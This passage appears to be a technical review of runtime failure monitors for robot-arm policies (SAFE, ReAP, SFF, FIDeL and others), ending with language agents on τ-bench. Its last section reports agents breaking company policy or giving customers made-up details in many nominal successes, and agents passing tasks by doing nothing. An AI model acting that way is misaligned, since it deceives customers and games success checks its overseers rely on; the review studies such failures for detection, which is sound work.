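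On a real robot, the probe's AUROC for individual moments averaged 0.72 across six tasks, although the paper gives an overall figure of 0.78. Its lowest score was 0.26, well below chance, for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. The researchers suggest that a spill may take up too little of the image to change the activations much, but a probe trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the pouring task. Each task had only 20 test runs, so neither the 0.26 nor the 0.84 is very reliable.

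## Robot arms: learning from labelled failures

A monitor trained on examples of a robot failing can learn which behaviour leads to failure, instead of flagging everything unusual. Collecting failures for every task takes a lot of work, so in *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one monitor on successes and failures from several tasks and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

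Vision-language-action models, which can attempt many different tasks, controlled the robots. On unfamiliar tasks, these models typically succeed 30% to 60% of the time, so a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar task would often be wrong.

### How SAFE scores an episode

SAFE takes the policy's activations from its final layer, just before the policy turns them into movements, and condenses them into one list of numbers e for each planning step. In the version called SAFE-MLP, a two-layer network g turns each list into a single number, which the function σ squeezes to between 0 and 1. The score at step t is the running total:

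s = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training pushes this total towards t in failed episodes and towards zero in successful ones. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and gives a score between 0 and 1. Both versions need only one label per episode, success or failure.

The threshold varies with time and comes from successful episodes, as in FAIL-Detect. The failures therefore shape SAFE's score but not its threshold.

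### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on four combinations of policy and simulator, and on a real arm performing 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. They held out some tasks at random and repeated the tests with different tasks held out. The table shows average AUROC.

| Monitor | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
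|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

The last three rows are novelty scores, but here all three also use labelled failures. The researchers trained one copy of logpZO on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the second copy's score from the first's. They did the same with RND, the two-network score that FIPER uses. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to successful steps minus the distance to failed ones. All three scores rise when behaviour is rare among successes and common among failures, so they roughly estimate the ratio f/s.

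The table therefore compares ways of using labelled reference data. SAFE's advantage on unseen tasks suggests that a small classifier generalises better than a pair of novelty models, but it does not measure how much the labelled failures helped.

Other baselines needed no training episodes, because they only measured how much the policy's planned actions varied. Two of them had the highest AUROC on unseen tasks, each in one of the four simulated combinations. STAC, which compares successive plans, reached 0.853 with the policy π0-FAST, and the variance of gripper commands reached 0.752 with π0. Both had to sample ten plans at every step, which slows down a large policy.

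On the real arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common. In simulation, most of π0-FAST's failures were unstable movements that left the arm in an odd position outside the camera's view. A monitor that has learned this pattern from seven tasks can recognise it in three others.

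The thresholds transferred less reliably. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five sets of tests and exceeded it in the other three.

### A comparison on the same recorded runs

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use labelled reference data with monitors that use only successes, on recorded runs of a two-armed robot. The paper's own monitor, also called ReAP, learns from both successes and failures. One network scores the risk in the current camera images, and another predicts how the first network's representation of the scene will change if the robot makes its next planned movements. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted scene looks too risky.

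The table shows balanced accuracy on 40 test runs per task.

| Monitor | Training episodes | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Successes and failures | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| SAFE-MLP | Successes and failures | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| RND | Successes | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| logpZO | Successes | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER | Successes | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |

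SAFE-MLP did better than the success-only monitors on cloth, tied with logpZO on plates, and did much worse than FIPER on cubes. If half the 40 runs failed, classifying one run differently would change balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one monitor is better than another.

Success-only monitors also did well in simulation, with the highest balanced accuracy in three of four combinations of policy and tasks (FIPER in two and RND in one). But FIPER's alarms could be very late. When the OpenVLA policy failed, they came on average almost half an episode after the estimated start of the failure, while ReAP's came slightly before it.

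These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reference data, because the monitors differ in too many other ways:

- **Signals.** SAFE-MLP and logpZO use the policy's activations, ReAP uses images and planned movements, and FIPER also measures how widely the plans spread.
- **Amount of data.** Only 40 episodes were available for training on the cube task, and the success-only monitors had to discard the failed ones.
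- **Thresholds.** FIPER kept its original procedure, while the researchers chose among six procedures for most of the others.
- **Labels.** They retrained SAFE with labels that rise during a failed episode. On OpenVLA's simulated runs, this change alone lowered SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687, a bigger difference than separates it from logpZO on any of the three real tasks.

A cleaner experiment would keep the signals and formula fixed and change only the episodes. The nearest-neighbour score in *SAFE* would suit this because dropping the distance to failed steps would turn it into a success-only monitor.

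### Which steps of a failed episode are failures?

Suppose a robot carries a pot correctly for 300 steps and then drops it. SAFE labels every step of the episode as a failure, including the 300 correct ones. This is partly justified because the score is meant to predict how the episode will end. If similar steps also occur in successful episodes, a well-trained classifier gives them an intermediate score that reflects how often episodes containing them fail.

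However, these labels also reward a monitor for recognising difficult tasks. In one simulated test, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so the monitor was probably responding to the task or the starting scene. This could be a useful warning, but it isn't evidence that the monitor can spot a mistake in progress.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the steps after a mistake teach a monitor to recognise a failed scene instead of what comes before one. They had Gemini, a model that can analyse video, mark the onset of each failure, meaning the earliest point at which the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. They then trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, with four labelling schemes.

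| Scheme | Early steps | Steps just before onset | Steps after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | Failure | Failure | Left out |
| Onset | Success | Failure | Left out |
| Post-onset | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Whole trajectory, as in SAFE | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Of the schemes compared, the pre-onset scheme gave the best early detection on LIBERO-X, a simulated collection of more than 200 tasks. It still labels early steps as failures even when nothing has gone wrong yet. It differs from SAFE's labels only in removing the steps after the failure begins.

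Podolinsky and colleagues also compared VLA-TuG with SAFE-LSTM. They measured the share of failures flagged by the time of onset, averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging episodes at random from the start would score 20%. On held-out LIBERO-X tasks, both monitors scored about 40%. When a whole skill was missing from training, VLA-TuG scored 39% and SAFE-LSTM 30%. On an unseen real task, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE-LSTM 25%, only slightly better than random. The monitors differ in more than their labels, so the test of the four schemes is better evidence about labelling.

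Liu and colleagues avoided marking when each failure began by letting the label rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the failed episode. Early steps get lower labels than later ones, regardless of when the mistake happened. If a robot drops the pot a tenth of the way through, the label at that moment is only 0.1.

Rising labels improved both balanced accuracy and the timing of alarms for ReAP's image network. For SAFE-MLP, they moved the average first alarm from 93% of the way through a failed episode to 64%, counting missed failures as 100%, but lowered balanced accuracy, as described above.

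Some failures have no clear onset. Gu and colleagues found that a frozen arm might recover or stay stuck, and that a robot might keep missing an object until time ran out. They asked annotators to mark when they would have taken over, usually after a few seconds of freezing or several failed grasps. A more patient annotator would have marked a later onset, and the same alarm would then have counted as earlier.

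### When episode length reveals the outcome

In LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks used in most of these studies, an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, or at a time limit if it never does. Failures therefore last longer than successes, and a monitor could separate the two perfectly by counting steps.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that uses only elapsed time. On one set of LIBERO tasks, this monitor flagged every failure with a false alarm rate of 10%.

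Gu and colleagues corrected for this by ignoring all scores after the last step of each task's shortest episode. Every episode is still running up to that step, so its length can't be used to predict whether it will fail, and the clock's AUROC drops to exactly 0.5. However, if successful runs of a task take between 200 and 500 steps, the comparison ends at step 200, and a monitor gets no credit for detecting a failure that begins later.

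On the real arm, every episode of a task ran for the same time, whatever the outcome. This also prevents episode length from revealing the outcome, but a successful robot may finish early, leaving the rest of the episode to show a completed task. In the paper's examples, SAFE-MLP's running total stopped rising once the task was done. Part of its AUROC on the real arm may therefore come from recognising finished tasks, which is easier than predicting failure.

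Thresholds can reintroduce episode length. The best thresholds for ReAP's image network varied with the fraction of the episode that had passed. On OpenVLA's runs, the network's balanced accuracy was 0.744 with these thresholds, but 0.645 with similar thresholds based on the step number. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative time aligns episodes of different lengths. But if the total length comes from a finished recording, the threshold also uses information that a monitor would not have while the robot was still working.

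Task difficulty can inflate AUROC in a similar way. If a robot usually fails at one task and usually succeeds at another, a monitor can rank episodes well just by identifying the task. Jadhav and colleagues therefore compare each failure only with successes at the same task.

### Using failures to set the threshold

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG's threshold on both successes and failures, with one target for false alarms and another for failures detected by the time they began. If the calibration episodes could not support both targets, the method set no threshold.

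The two targets also give a minimum for precision. If a share p of episodes fail, the detection rate is at least β and the false alarm rate is at most α, then precision is at least

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

If a monitor flags 70% of failed episodes and 20% of successful ones, 78% of its alarms are correct when half of all episodes fail, but only 16% are correct when one in 20 fails.

The tests on LIBERO-X consisted of 14 runs, which covered ten divisions of the tasks into seen and unseen. Depending on the targets, the method set no threshold in four to seven of the runs. In the rest, it always met both its false alarm target and its detection target on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of cases. That comparison somewhat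 favours the new method, because the conformal threshold also had to cover the runs where the new method set no threshold.

### Failures from altered conditions

A failure may look different when the lighting, the objects or the wording of the instruction changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes by collecting labelled episodes with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction. They added these episodes to the data for training the score, the data for setting the threshold, or both.

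The table gives F1, which combines precision and detection rate, averaged over nine threshold settings. The last row gives the F1 that a monitor would score if it raised an alarm in every episode.

| Where the new episodes went | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original SAFE) | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
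| Threshold | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| Constant alarm | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |

Changing the training data raised F1 more than changing the threshold data in all four settings. On the real robot with π0, however, the original monitor performed badly, and even the improved versions had a lower F1 than flagging every episode. Flagging everything scores well there because more than half of the test episodes failed and F1 doesn't count successes that are correctly left unflagged.

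The new episodes also added more failures. For π0 in simulation, the original training data contained 436 successes but only 16 failures, and the altered conditions supplied another 15. Some of the improvement may have come from having nearly twice as many failures, whatever conditions produced them. Adding the same number of failures from the original conditions would have tested this.

Simulation can provide some of the missing data. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a score on simulated episodes and set its threshold from real episodes under altered conditions. They found that it outperformed a score that used only their small set of real episodes.

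### Monitors that keep learning

Nobody can collect failures from every condition in advance, but a robot in use produces a new labelled episode each time someone records whether it succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues built a monitor, SFF, that learns from these outcomes. They first train a small network on 140 episodes in ordinary conditions. Its hidden layers then stay fixed, and only the weights of its last layer, θ, change after each episode. Leaving out two minor terms, the new weights minimise

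Σ (1/n) Σ (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

The outer sum runs over episodes and the inner one over the n steps of each. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and z is the fixed network's description of a step. Dividing by n stops long failed episodes from dominating. The last term keeps the weights near their original values θ₀ until there are enough outcomes to justify changing them.

The threshold moves only after successes. In the simulated tests, a false alarm raised it by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowered it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one success in ten raises an alarm. Updating the threshold after every episode instead cut the detection rate from 94% to 29%, because the rule then limited correct alarms too, as a threshold calibrated on all episodes does.

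They compared SFF with the unchanged original network and with a novelty monitor, which measured distance from the successful episodes among the first 140 and never learned from failures. All three used the same policy activations and threshold rule. The table shows AUROC after changes to lighting, objects, cameras or the robot, along with the failure rate in ordinary conditions.

| Simulated tasks | Ordinary failure rate | Labelled, unchanged | Labelled, still learning (SFF) | Success-only novelty |
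|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 12% | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 13% | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 17% | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another policy | 22% | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26% | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |

SFF beat the unchanged monitor in four of the five sets. The novelty monitor beat the unchanged monitor in the three sets with the lowest failure rates. At a failure rate of 12%, 140 episodes contain about 17 failures, which may be too few to train a good classifier. Five sets are not enough to establish the pattern, but it fits the idea that a labelled reference is worth using only if it contains enough failures.

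The test also favoured the novelty score. AUROC compared episodes only within the same condition, so a change that raised every score equally did not lower the result. The researchers also left out recoloured walls, the one change they had chosen to be harmless, where a novelty monitor with a fixed threshold would have been at greatest risk of false alarms. When they added the novelty score to SFF's score on LIBERO-Goal, the combination beat SFF by 0.040 but did not beat novelty alone.

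The real-robot test used 434 recorded runs of four policies, replayed in sequences that each switched without warning to another task or another version of the policy. After the switch, the unchanged monitor had an average AUROC of 0.536, barely above chance, compared with 0.656 for SFF. SFF needed time to adapt. It did no better than the unchanged monitor over the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor.

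Before the switch, SFF did worse than the unchanged monitor (0.56 against 0.62). With few new outcomes and no change to adapt to, the updates mostly added noise.

Old labels were still somewhat useful after conditions changed. Resetting SFF's last layer to its original weights at each change lowered AUROC in all five simulated sets and on the real runs. In four of the five simulated sets, training the last layer only on episodes from the current condition did worse than leaving the monitor unchanged.

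Label errors mattered more than delays. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation. Losing half the outcomes made no clear difference in simulation but lowered AUROC by 0.060 on the real runs, where outcomes were scarcer.

### When the policy changes

A new version of a policy can make a monitor's reference data out of date even if the robot's surroundings stay the same. SAFE is especially vulnerable to this because retraining the policy can change what the policy's activations mean. ReAP uses camera images and planned movements, so it can be applied directly to another policy. When Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA's episodes and tested it on π0's, its balanced accuracy was 0.818, compared with 0.865 when it was trained on π0's own episodes. When they trained it on π0's episodes and tested it on OpenVLA's, its balanced accuracy was 0.676, compared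 with 0.770 when it was trained on OpenVLA's own.

Better policies also leave fewer failures to learn from. Podolinsky and colleagues had to add a version of LIBERO with partly hidden objects because their two policies succeeded in most ordinary episodes. Gu and colleagues dropped a task that the policy completed 98% of the time. Failures collected by making the task harder may differ from the few that still occur in normal use.

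The remaining failures may also be harder to see. An arm that swings out of the camera's view is easy to detect, and developers are likely to fix such behaviour early. In some of the simulated tests in *SAFE*, human annotators saw nothing wrong with some failed runs until time ran out. The robot was probably doing the task correctly but too slowly, and Gu and colleagues think these failures are hard for monitors to detect as well. Reference data from an older policy would contain many of the obvious failures and relatively few of the less visible ones.

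Across policies, however, failure detection does not steadily improve or worsen with success rate. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.804 for π0-FAST, which succeeded 60% of the time, and 0.733 for π0, which succeeded 85% of the time. For OpenVLA, which had the lowest success rate at 54%, the AUROC was 0.735, almost the same as for π0. ReAP did better on π0's failures than on OpenVLA's. A policy's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how easily its failures can be detected, and a team that updates a policy needs to examine the new failures.

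## Robot arms: telling harmless deviations from failures

A team with no recorded failures can still try to separate harmless novelty from failure by adding a second check to a monitor built only from successful runs. The monitor flags unusual moments, and a model with some general knowledge of the task judges whether each one is a failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents such a system, FIDeL, for robots that learn from demonstrations. Its second check is a vision-language model, which should let the robot continue when a fly lands on the table but stop the robot when it spills a cup.

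### How FIDeL measures novelty

FIDeL's reference data is at most a few dozen expert demonstrations. It builds a memory from half of them and uses the other half to set its thresholds. A pretrained vision network divides each image into patches and computes a list of features for each patch. For every patch at every time step, the memory stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the demonstrations.

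FIDeL measures the distance from each patch in a new image to each patch in a remembered image, scaled by the stored standard deviations. It then applies optimal transport, which finds the way to match the two sets of patches that gives the smallest total distance while using every patch.

Suppose a remembered image has one patch showing a cup and one showing bare table, and both patches of the new image show cups. The distance is 1 between two cups and 9 between a cup and the table. If each new patch were matched to the closest remembered patch, both would match the remembered cup, and the average distance would be 1. Optimal transport uses each remembered patch only once, so one of the new cups has to match the table, and the average rises to 5. An extra object therefore raises the score, while a cup that has only moved can still match the remembered cup.

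The anomaly score is the lowest matching cost across all the remembered time steps. Being slow does not raise a robot's score, because its images can match an earlier stage of the demonstrations. The score also ignores order, so if a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each image may still match some moment in a demonstration. By the same logic, a robot that froze in an ordinary position would keep a low score.

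FIDeL uses a form of conformal threshold that varies by image patch and task stage. It flags an image when the share of patches above their thresholds exceeds a limit chosen by the user.

### Asking whether the deviation matters

FIDeL sends each flagged image to Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, along with a written description of the task, the demonstration image that matched best, and a heatmap of the patches that matched worst. It instructs the model to identify what is unusual and then classify it as harmless or a failure.

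The model examines only flagged images, so it can cancel alarms but not raise new ones. FIDeL therefore misses any failure that looks like a demonstration. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) notes that some failures come from inconsistent planned actions, with no obvious visual anomaly, so it pairs a novelty score with a check on successive plans.

### Two sets of labels

To test FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues recorded a dataset called BotFails. People steered a robot arm through six domestic tasks, such as pouring coffee, and four industrial ones, such as sorting screws. They deliberately introduced anomalies, including failures, such as a spilled cup, and harmless deviations, such as a person walking past in the background.

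The dataset's description on the sharing site Hugging Face (kantine, *BotFails*) lists 144 test episodes, and 10 to 20 normal episodes for each task. If FIDeL used those normal episodes, at most ten per task were left for calibration. FIDeL splits these again, using one part to find the average score and the other to set the margin above it. That would leave at most nine episodes for the margin, too few for a conformal threshold to guarantee a false alarm rate below 10%.

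In a second test, a learned policy controlled a soldering robot. The researchers could not choose what went wrong, so there were fewer kinds of anomaly, but the robot made the mistakes itself. In both tests, one set of labels marks anomalies and another marks only those that are failures. Stray screws in the soldering area count only as an anomaly, while dropping the iron also counts as a failure.

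### What changes when harmless anomalies count as normal

Rolland and colleagues first measured how well FIDeL's score detects anomalies of any kind, before any filtering. The table gives AUROC for individual frames.

| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's matching score | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Autoencoder | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| STAC | not tested | 0.536 |

STAC needs a policy's planned actions, which BotFails lacks because people steered the robots. FIDeL had the highest AUROC in both tests, but these scores measure how well a monitor detects novelty, so flagging the harmless stray screws raises a score as much as flagging the dropped iron.

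The researchers then relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal and left the detector unchanged. On soldering, the share of non-failures it correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a detector passes 540 of 600 ordinary frames, or 90%, and 40 of 200 frames with harmless anomalies. Once the harmless anomalies count as normal, its pass rate falls to 580 of 800 frames, or 72.5%.

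With the vision-language model as a filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of non-failure frames. The filter recovered much of the lost performance, but FIDeL still raised false alarms on about a quarter of non-failure frames, so if one frame in ten showed a failure, only about 27% of alarms would be correct.

On the project's website, Rolland and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy of 78.65% on BotFails and 77.71% on soldering, over 20 points above the best baseline. Weighted accuracy averages the two rates, weighting each by the share of frames it applies to, so it equals the share of all frames classified correctly. If the detection figures above are for soldering, they imply that about 74% of soldering frames showed no failure. A monitor that never raised an alarm would then have scored about 74%, close to FIDeL's 77.71%, so the two rates are more informative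 than weighted accuracy.

Among the complete systems used as baselines, FAIL-Detect raised too many alarms and Sentinel too few. These systems also detect novelty differently from FIDeL, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

### What filtering costs

In one soldering episode that Rolland and colleagues plotted, the filter removed false alarms but also cancelled a few correct ones. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) measured this loss of correct alarms for a different filter. Its monitor scores novelty separately for each pair of objects, such as the gripper and a cup. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model compares clips from successful demonstrations and ranks how much each pair matters at each stage. The robot's policy learns to predict this importance, and the monitor ignores novelty in pairs that do not currently matter.

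They tested the monitor on 135 failed and 43 successful runs, with objects in new positions and unrelated objects in the background.

| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty in any pair | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Novelty in important pairs only | 58.5% | 11.6% |

The filter removed 25 of 30 false alarms but also 37 of 116 correct ones. When the task was to stand a fallen cup upright, the unfiltered monitor was useless because it flagged every run. But when the robot poured a ball from a cup into a bowl, the filter removed five correct alarms and no false ones. Filtering is worthwhile only if the detector often flags harmless novelty, which a team can check by testing the detector on a few successful runs under changed conditions.

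Using a vision-language model also takes time. FIDeL saves computation by calling the model only for flagged images, but Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false alarms would slow it down. Schneider and colleagues avoid this problem by using their model only before deployment.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, found a way for a robot to act safely while it waits for a slow model's answer. Their drone had a fast novelty detector and a slower language model that judged whether an anomaly was dangerous. Computing the features for the fast check took about 0.03 seconds, while GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average. After an alarm, the drone followed a path from which it could still reach its alternative landing sites. In simulations that allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, it always reached the site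 the model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay did so 23% of the time. Newer models may answer faster. A robot arm can often pause while it waits, but pausing does not help if it has already dropped something.

### How far the judge can be trusted

Sinha and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on written descriptions of unusual scenes that an air taxi might encounter. When the model reasoned step by step, it called for a safety response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. However, the descriptions named the relevant objects, which a model working from camera images has to identify first.

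*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 completed robot attempts. The best model had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully inserted. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which appears to be the model FIDeL uses, reached only 55.5% in a supplementary test.

FIDeL gives its model two extra inputs, a demonstration image for comparison and a heatmap showing where to look. Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, so the heatmap may help too.

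They also read some of one model's reasoning and noticed that the model tended to treat attempts as successful when the evidence was unclear. A filter with this tendency would cancel correct alarms, especially for failures that are hard to see, such as a gripper that has closed on nothing.

FailBench includes the BotFails test episodes, but it counts an episode as a failure if any frame contains an anomaly, which makes 108 of the 144 episodes failures. FailBench would mark a model wrong for correctly ignoring a person in the background, so its BotFails scores do not measure how well a model would filter FIDeL's alarms.

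*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that, in tests on a robot closing a box, vision-language models raised many false alarms from a single image and far fewer from video. FIDeL's model gets only one current image, although the demonstration image it also gets may partly make up for this. With video, Sentinel caught every failure in the box test and had a false alarm rate of 13%. But its vision-language model also received the time limit and reported failure once the limit had passed, so some of those detections may have required little understanding of the task.

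### A failure classifier alongside the novelty detector

An earlier design, by a different team from ReAP's, uses a classifier trained on the robot's own history to identify failures. Liu, Dass and colleagues describe it in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023). They built it for robots that work with a person on call. An alarm prompts the person to watch, and the person decides whether to take over.

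The monitor predicts 200 possible versions of the next ten steps. It measures how far the predicted states are from the nearest states in expert demonstrations, and raises an alarm if the average distance is too large. Otherwise, the classifier estimates whether the predicted states will lead to failure. The monitor then raises an alarm only after the classifier has predicted failure at five of the last ten steps.

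The classifier's labels come from human interventions. Steps just before a person took over are labeled as failures, even though the person usually prevented the failure. This is safer than letting the robot fail, but someone has to watch the robot constantly during a first round. As with takeovers from self-driving cars, the labels also depend on what worried the person, and only one person supervised each task.

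By the third round, the robot and its human helper together completed 83% to 100% of attempts on four tasks. An earlier method that also combined novelty with predicted risk reached 58% to 88%. The 2023 monitor's alarms also overlapped more with human interventions, but the overlap was still small. At most 32% of the time steps flagged by either the monitor or the person were flagged by both.

Liu and colleagues then tested each part of the monitor alone on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut and threading. The full monitor led to more successes than either part. The novelty detector caught visibly unfamiliar states, while the classifier caught small errors at critical moments that the novelty detector could miss. When an object has to fit into a tight hole, for example, images of success and failure may differ by only a few pixels.

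### Extending the design to a fleet

A sequel, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extended the monitor to many tasks and changed its reference data. The novelty detector measures distance from clusters of states sampled from all deployment rounds, including the robot's mistakes before a person stepped in. This is closer to an all-episodes reference and makes the monitor less likely to flag harmless situations the robot has met before. However, recurring mistakes also come to look normal, so the classifier has to catch them.

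The novelty threshold depends on how much help the robot needs. If a is the share of time that the robot works without human control, the threshold is set at this percentile of the distances in held-out data:

95.2 − 17.7e^(−3.2a)

This formula gives the 77th percentile for a robot under constant human control and the 94th for one that needs no help. The paper's version uses the human share in place of a, but that would reverse the effect the paper describes. To calibrate a threshold on all episodes, the builder needs a rough idea of the failure rate, which the intervention rate provides.

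The researchers compared the alarms with the moments when a person who was watching constantly chose to intervene.

| Simulated task | Novelty alone | Classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
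| Opening a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |

The paper calls this measure overlap accuracy but gives no formula. If it is the share of human interventions that the monitor also flagged, the combination could not have scored lower than either part, because it raises every alarm that either part raises. The gains show that the two parts often caught different problems. With the microwave, each part would have caught at least a fifth of the interventions that the other missed, allowing for rounding. But the table would not show how many false alarms the combination added.

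### Choosing between the designs

FIDeL raises an alarm when an image is both novel and classified as a failure by the vision-language model. The monitors with classifiers raise an alarm when either the state is novel or the classifier predicts failure, so they make different mistakes from FIDeL.

| Situation | FIDeL | Novelty detector with failure classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless novelty | No alarm if the model recognises it as harmless | False alarm |
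| Novel failure | Alarm if the model recognises it as a failure | Alarm |
| Familiar failure | Missed | Alarm if the classifier has learned the pattern |

FIDeL suits a kitchen where people walk past and objects change every day, provided that failures are easy to see. It needs only demonstrations and a written description of each task, and a team can replace the vision-language model when a better one appears. It is a poor choice for assembly work with tight tolerances, where current models can barely distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one.

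The classifier design is better for a fixed workstation where the same small mistakes recur and a person can supervise the first round. Its false alarms over new but harmless behavior are much easier to accept if someone only has to look than if every alarm stops the production line.

A team could also combine the designs by sending only the novelty alarms to a vision-language model and letting the classifier raise alarms directly. That would cover familiar failures and still filter out some harmless novelty. However, the classifier's output is unreliable far from its training data, so it might raise false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the vision-language model had labeled harmless.

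## Customer-service agents: what happens when failures enter the reference

Most of the robot studies compared monitors that differed in several ways at once. Naagarajan and Streif ran more controlled tests on language agents. They started with a reference made up only of successes, then added failures to it, made it smaller or let it go out of date, while keeping the monitor's signals and formula fixed.

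### The airline and retail tasks

The agents worked on τ-bench, a set of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A second language model plays the customer. The agent must follow the company's policies while it reads and edits records in a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain any information the task asks for.

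A silent failure is an episode in which the agent misses the goal without an error or crash. In one example, the agent looked up a customer's details and transferred the customer to a human colleague without changing the reservation. Naagarajan and Streif call this an omission, because the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. The alternative is a harmful action, a change to the database after which the correct steps no longer lead to the right result. When they replayed the 596 failures in their main dataset, they found a harmful action in only 66.

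That dataset contains 660 episodes, of which 64 succeeded. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers also tried agents from other model families, but none succeeded often enough on these tasks to supply a reference.

Even the 64 successes may not all show the agent doing its job well. Some tasks require no change to the database, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The Llama agent passed 23% and 4%. Some of its successes may therefore be episodes where nothing needed doing, and doing very little would count as normal in a reference built from them.

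More capable agents can commit violations even when they succeed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model to check how GPT-5 and two other agents had achieved their successes on τ-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company policy or giving the customer made-up details. A reference chosen by outcome alone would include these episodes, and a monitor that learned from them could treat the violations as normal.

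### Activations, text and episode length

The activation score is z, the distance described at the start, from the average successful step to the episode's most unusual step. The researchers compared it with a text score, which converts the agent's messages into a list of numbers representing their meaning and measures the distance from the average successful episode. Both scores use a success-only reference, and each successful episode is left out of the reference used to score it. The table also includes two measures of length that need no reference.

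| Score | AUROC, all episodes | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

On airline tasks, counting steps worked almost as well as reading the agent's activations. The agent tended to work longer before giving up on these tasks, whereas failed retail transcripts were slightly shorter than successful ones. The activation score also tends to rise with length, because an episode with more steps has more chances to contain an unusual one.

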